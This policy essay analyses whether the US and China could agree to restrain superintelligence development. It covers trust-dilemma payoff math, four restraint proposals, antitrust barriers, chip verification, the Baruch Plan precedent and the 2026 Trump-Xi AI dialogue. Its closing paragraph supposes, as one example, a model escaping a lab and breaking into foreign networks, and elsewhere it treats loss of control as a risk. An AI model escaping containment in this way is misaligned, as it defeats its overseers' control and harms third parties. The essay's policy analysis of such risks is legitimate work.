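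In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing even if its rival holds back. The table would show a prisoner's dilemma if each 2 were a 12. Both states would then race and get 1 each, although they would get 10 each if both held back.

Let p be the probability that the United States assigns to Chinese restraint. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the value of p.

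### Do the stakes really create a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, but the 11% threshold depends on very pessimistic payoffs. If 0 means ruin and 10 means safety, a payoff of 2 implies that even a state racing alone has an 80% chance of ruin, whether from war, loss of control or the collapse of its own democracy.

In a less extreme example from their paper, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government that cared only about its survival would build it, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too.

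The two examples fit a general pattern. Let d be the chance that racing ends in ruin for a state with no competitor. Suppose that two racing states are equally likely to win, and that losing is as bad as ruin. The confidence a state needs before it holds back is then (1 − d)/(1 + d):

| Risk of ruin for a state racing alone | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
|---|---|
| 10% | 82% |
| 30% | 54% |
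| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 11% |

The last row matches Katzke and Futerman's payoffs. The threshold is higher in the 90% example than in the first row because the United States is about to finish and so expects to win.

The model also depends on states wanting security rather than dominance. Suppose a government values sole control of superintelligence at v times the value of mutual restraint. The game is a trust dilemma only if (1 − d)v is less than 1, where d is the risk of ruin. With a 10% risk, a government that valued sole control just 12% more than mutual restraint would be in a prisoner's dilemma. With a 50% risk, it would have to value sole control more than twice as much for that to happen.

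So the claim holds for governments that consider superintelligence extremely dangerous or have little wish to dominate. It doesn't follow from the stakes alone, because officials facing the same danger can want different things, as the players did in RAND's crisis exercises. A national project could make officials more cautious by showing them alarming test results, or more competitive by surrounding them with people whose job is to win.

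### Four plans and what they require at home

Proposals for restraint differ in how much control a government would need over its labs. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) recommends a deal in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project led by the United States and other democracies. A shared US-Chinese lab would go further. The closest proposal to that is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis put forward in 2023. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for laws that slow separate private labs.

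| Plan | Who develops frontier AI | What Washington must do at home | China's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Private labs under joint regulation | Control data centers and limit the labs' progress | Equal partner |
| Forethought's project | One or more companies under contract | Ban frontier training outside the project | Can join, but not as a founder |
| Joint US-Chinese lab | One shared project | Merge its labs into the project or close them | Equal partner |
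| Amodei's pacing plan | Private labs | Pass laws on testing and speed | Coordinates on safety but remains under chip controls |

Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* sums up Plan A as an arms control deal that would give both countries time to make AI safe without worrying that the other was cutting corners. The deal requires a lot of power over the labs, but not a merger. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats the United States as if the president could command it. Private owners hold the labs and data centers, Congress controls laws and money, and courts decide property disputes.

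Merging the labs before negotiating would not avoid this objection, because a merger would have to get past the same owners, legislators and judges. A president with enough support to nationalize the labs could probably get a law passed to regulate them.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that a deal with China could coexist with private labs. The reader argued that a government that believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to need a deal was unlikely to leave the technology to companies. That is plausible, but the chemical weapons treaty shows that governments can restrict a dangerous technology without taking over the industry.

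*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a problem that a merger wouldn't solve. Under Plan A, a country that thinks the other is doing something unsafe may destroy the other's most valuable AI investments, and the other may respond in kind. The critique finds no adequate procedure for settling the dispute before either side attacks, and asks whether the plan is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in 1972 by creating a permanent commission where officials could raise suspected treaty violations privately.

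Forethought's project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to build into the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and at least six founders. The members would store encrypted parts of the weights in different countries, and every founder's leaders could shut down the data centers.

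These measures would do more to stop the United States from seizing the project than to reassure China. Forethought's plan would invite China to join and leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. Countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The plan also calls for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. China could see this as an American national project with more members. Forethought lists racing or conflict with an excluded China as a drawback.

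A joint US-Chinese lab would remove that fear, since both governments would see the same results. But the United States would immediately give up its lead, and either country could later leave with everything it had learned. Each would also have to check that the other wasn't secretly running a second lab. The rest of the world would face a single project with no competitor.

### Slowing private labs together

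Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He instead proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip controls.

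Chinese officials may be hard to persuade to accept that combination. Slowing down while the controls stay in place would help preserve the American lead, so they could see the agreement as a way to keep China in second place. But if American labs slow down alone, China catches up. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. If a law imposed a 14-day wait on every new generation of American models, and each generation otherwise took three months, Chinese labs that didn't slow down would erase a three-month lead in a little under two years.

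Labs that agree to slow down without a law face a different problem, the risk of antitrust suits. In a September 2026 letter, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the frontier labs to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). The Associated Press reported that two weeks later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

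Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage cooperation between competing labs. Merging the labs would remove the problem, because antitrust law generally doesn't treat parts of one organization as conspirators. A speed limit set by Congress would also remove it, because the labs would be obeying a law rather than making a private agreement. The suit therefore strengthens the case for legislation at least as much as the case for a national project.

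Congress might not regulate AI soon. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the prospects could improve when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though the White House may resist.

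### What inspectors would have to detect

Katzke and Futerman don't expect promises alone to hold when a state's survival is at stake, so they rely on verification. They draw on research by Coe and Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe add that agreements work best when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and the technology isn't integrated into the wider economy and armed forces.

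AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, because satellites could see the enormous data centers it would need, and a state could keep those data centers separate from the computers its military uses every day. A national project might be easier to find than several labs, but if it also developed cyberweapons, inspectors couldn't examine it without learning about the weapons too.

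Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan that relies on licensed data centers, auditors from both countries and control of 98.5% of AI chips. Some of the technology it needs is one to two years away. The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so the uncontrolled 1.5% would be about 300,000, roughly as many as in xAI's Colossus 1 data center. A secret project of that size would be small next to the licensed ones, but under a total ban on frontier development it might be the most advanced in the world.

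Finding the chips would be hard, given how many are smuggled into China despite American export controls. Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were being used for, since secret AI research could look much like serving customers.

Better software would gradually weaken any limit on chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips can do next year what takes 300,000 today. If progress is ten times faster, the number of chips needed falls by two-thirds about every five weeks. Inspectors would then have to monitor research as well as hardware. Planned Obsolescence favors complete research transparency so that both countries could identify and stop dangerous work, but this would be especially difficult for two secretive national projects.

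A short takeoff also leaves little time to respond. If inspectors need one month to discover cheating and the other government needs two months to act, the delay is 5% of a five-year takeoff but all of a three-month one. A cheater progressing at ten times today's speed would gain two and a half years of ordinary progress before anyone stopped it. Both countries would therefore need inspectors and limits in place before AI could automate its own research.

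### The Baruch Plan

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to prevent a nuclear arms race in 1946, when each government had clear authority over its own atomic program. In March, a State Department report proposed an international authority to own uranium mines and run the most dangerous nuclear plants. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. His version would have stopped any country from vetoing punishment for violations, and the United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working.

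Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and then work out the controls. He also wanted to keep the veto. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

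Even with only two main parties, the negotiations failed because each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could check for a Soviet program. Stalin's bomb project was also well under way, so he had little reason to accept a permanent disadvantage.

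Forethought's project has a similar weakness. China would have to stop training frontier models and depend on an organization in which the United States had most of the votes.

The two superpowers did reach agreements later, when each could destroy the other. They limited missile defenses in 1972, and in 1987 they agreed to eliminate 2,692 missiles and let inspectors check. That history somewhat supports the hope that two comparable AI powers would restrain each other. But the 1972 treaty came 26 years after Baruch's proposal, and the Cuban Missile Crisis happened in between.

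### Where US-Chinese talks stand

Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House expected the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, described it more modestly as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

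Trump's commitment to cooperation is uncertain. Within a week of the visit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down calls to work more closely with Beijing. But his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, kept preparing for the dialogue. He said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the two sides would use it to share methods for testing AI and set up a direct channel to warn of serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

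Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement is broader than the two countries' 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons, but neither side could easily check whether the other was complying. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue also held a session in November.

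Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported plans for an "action plan" on strategic stability. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) observed that the dispute over chips continued. The American rule restricting China's use of overseas data centers took effect on the day the leaders met.

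None of the measures announced so far would limit training runs or automated AI research. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, for example if a model escaped from a lab and broke into foreign networks. It would be much less useful against deliberate cheating, since a government running a secret project wouldn't report it.
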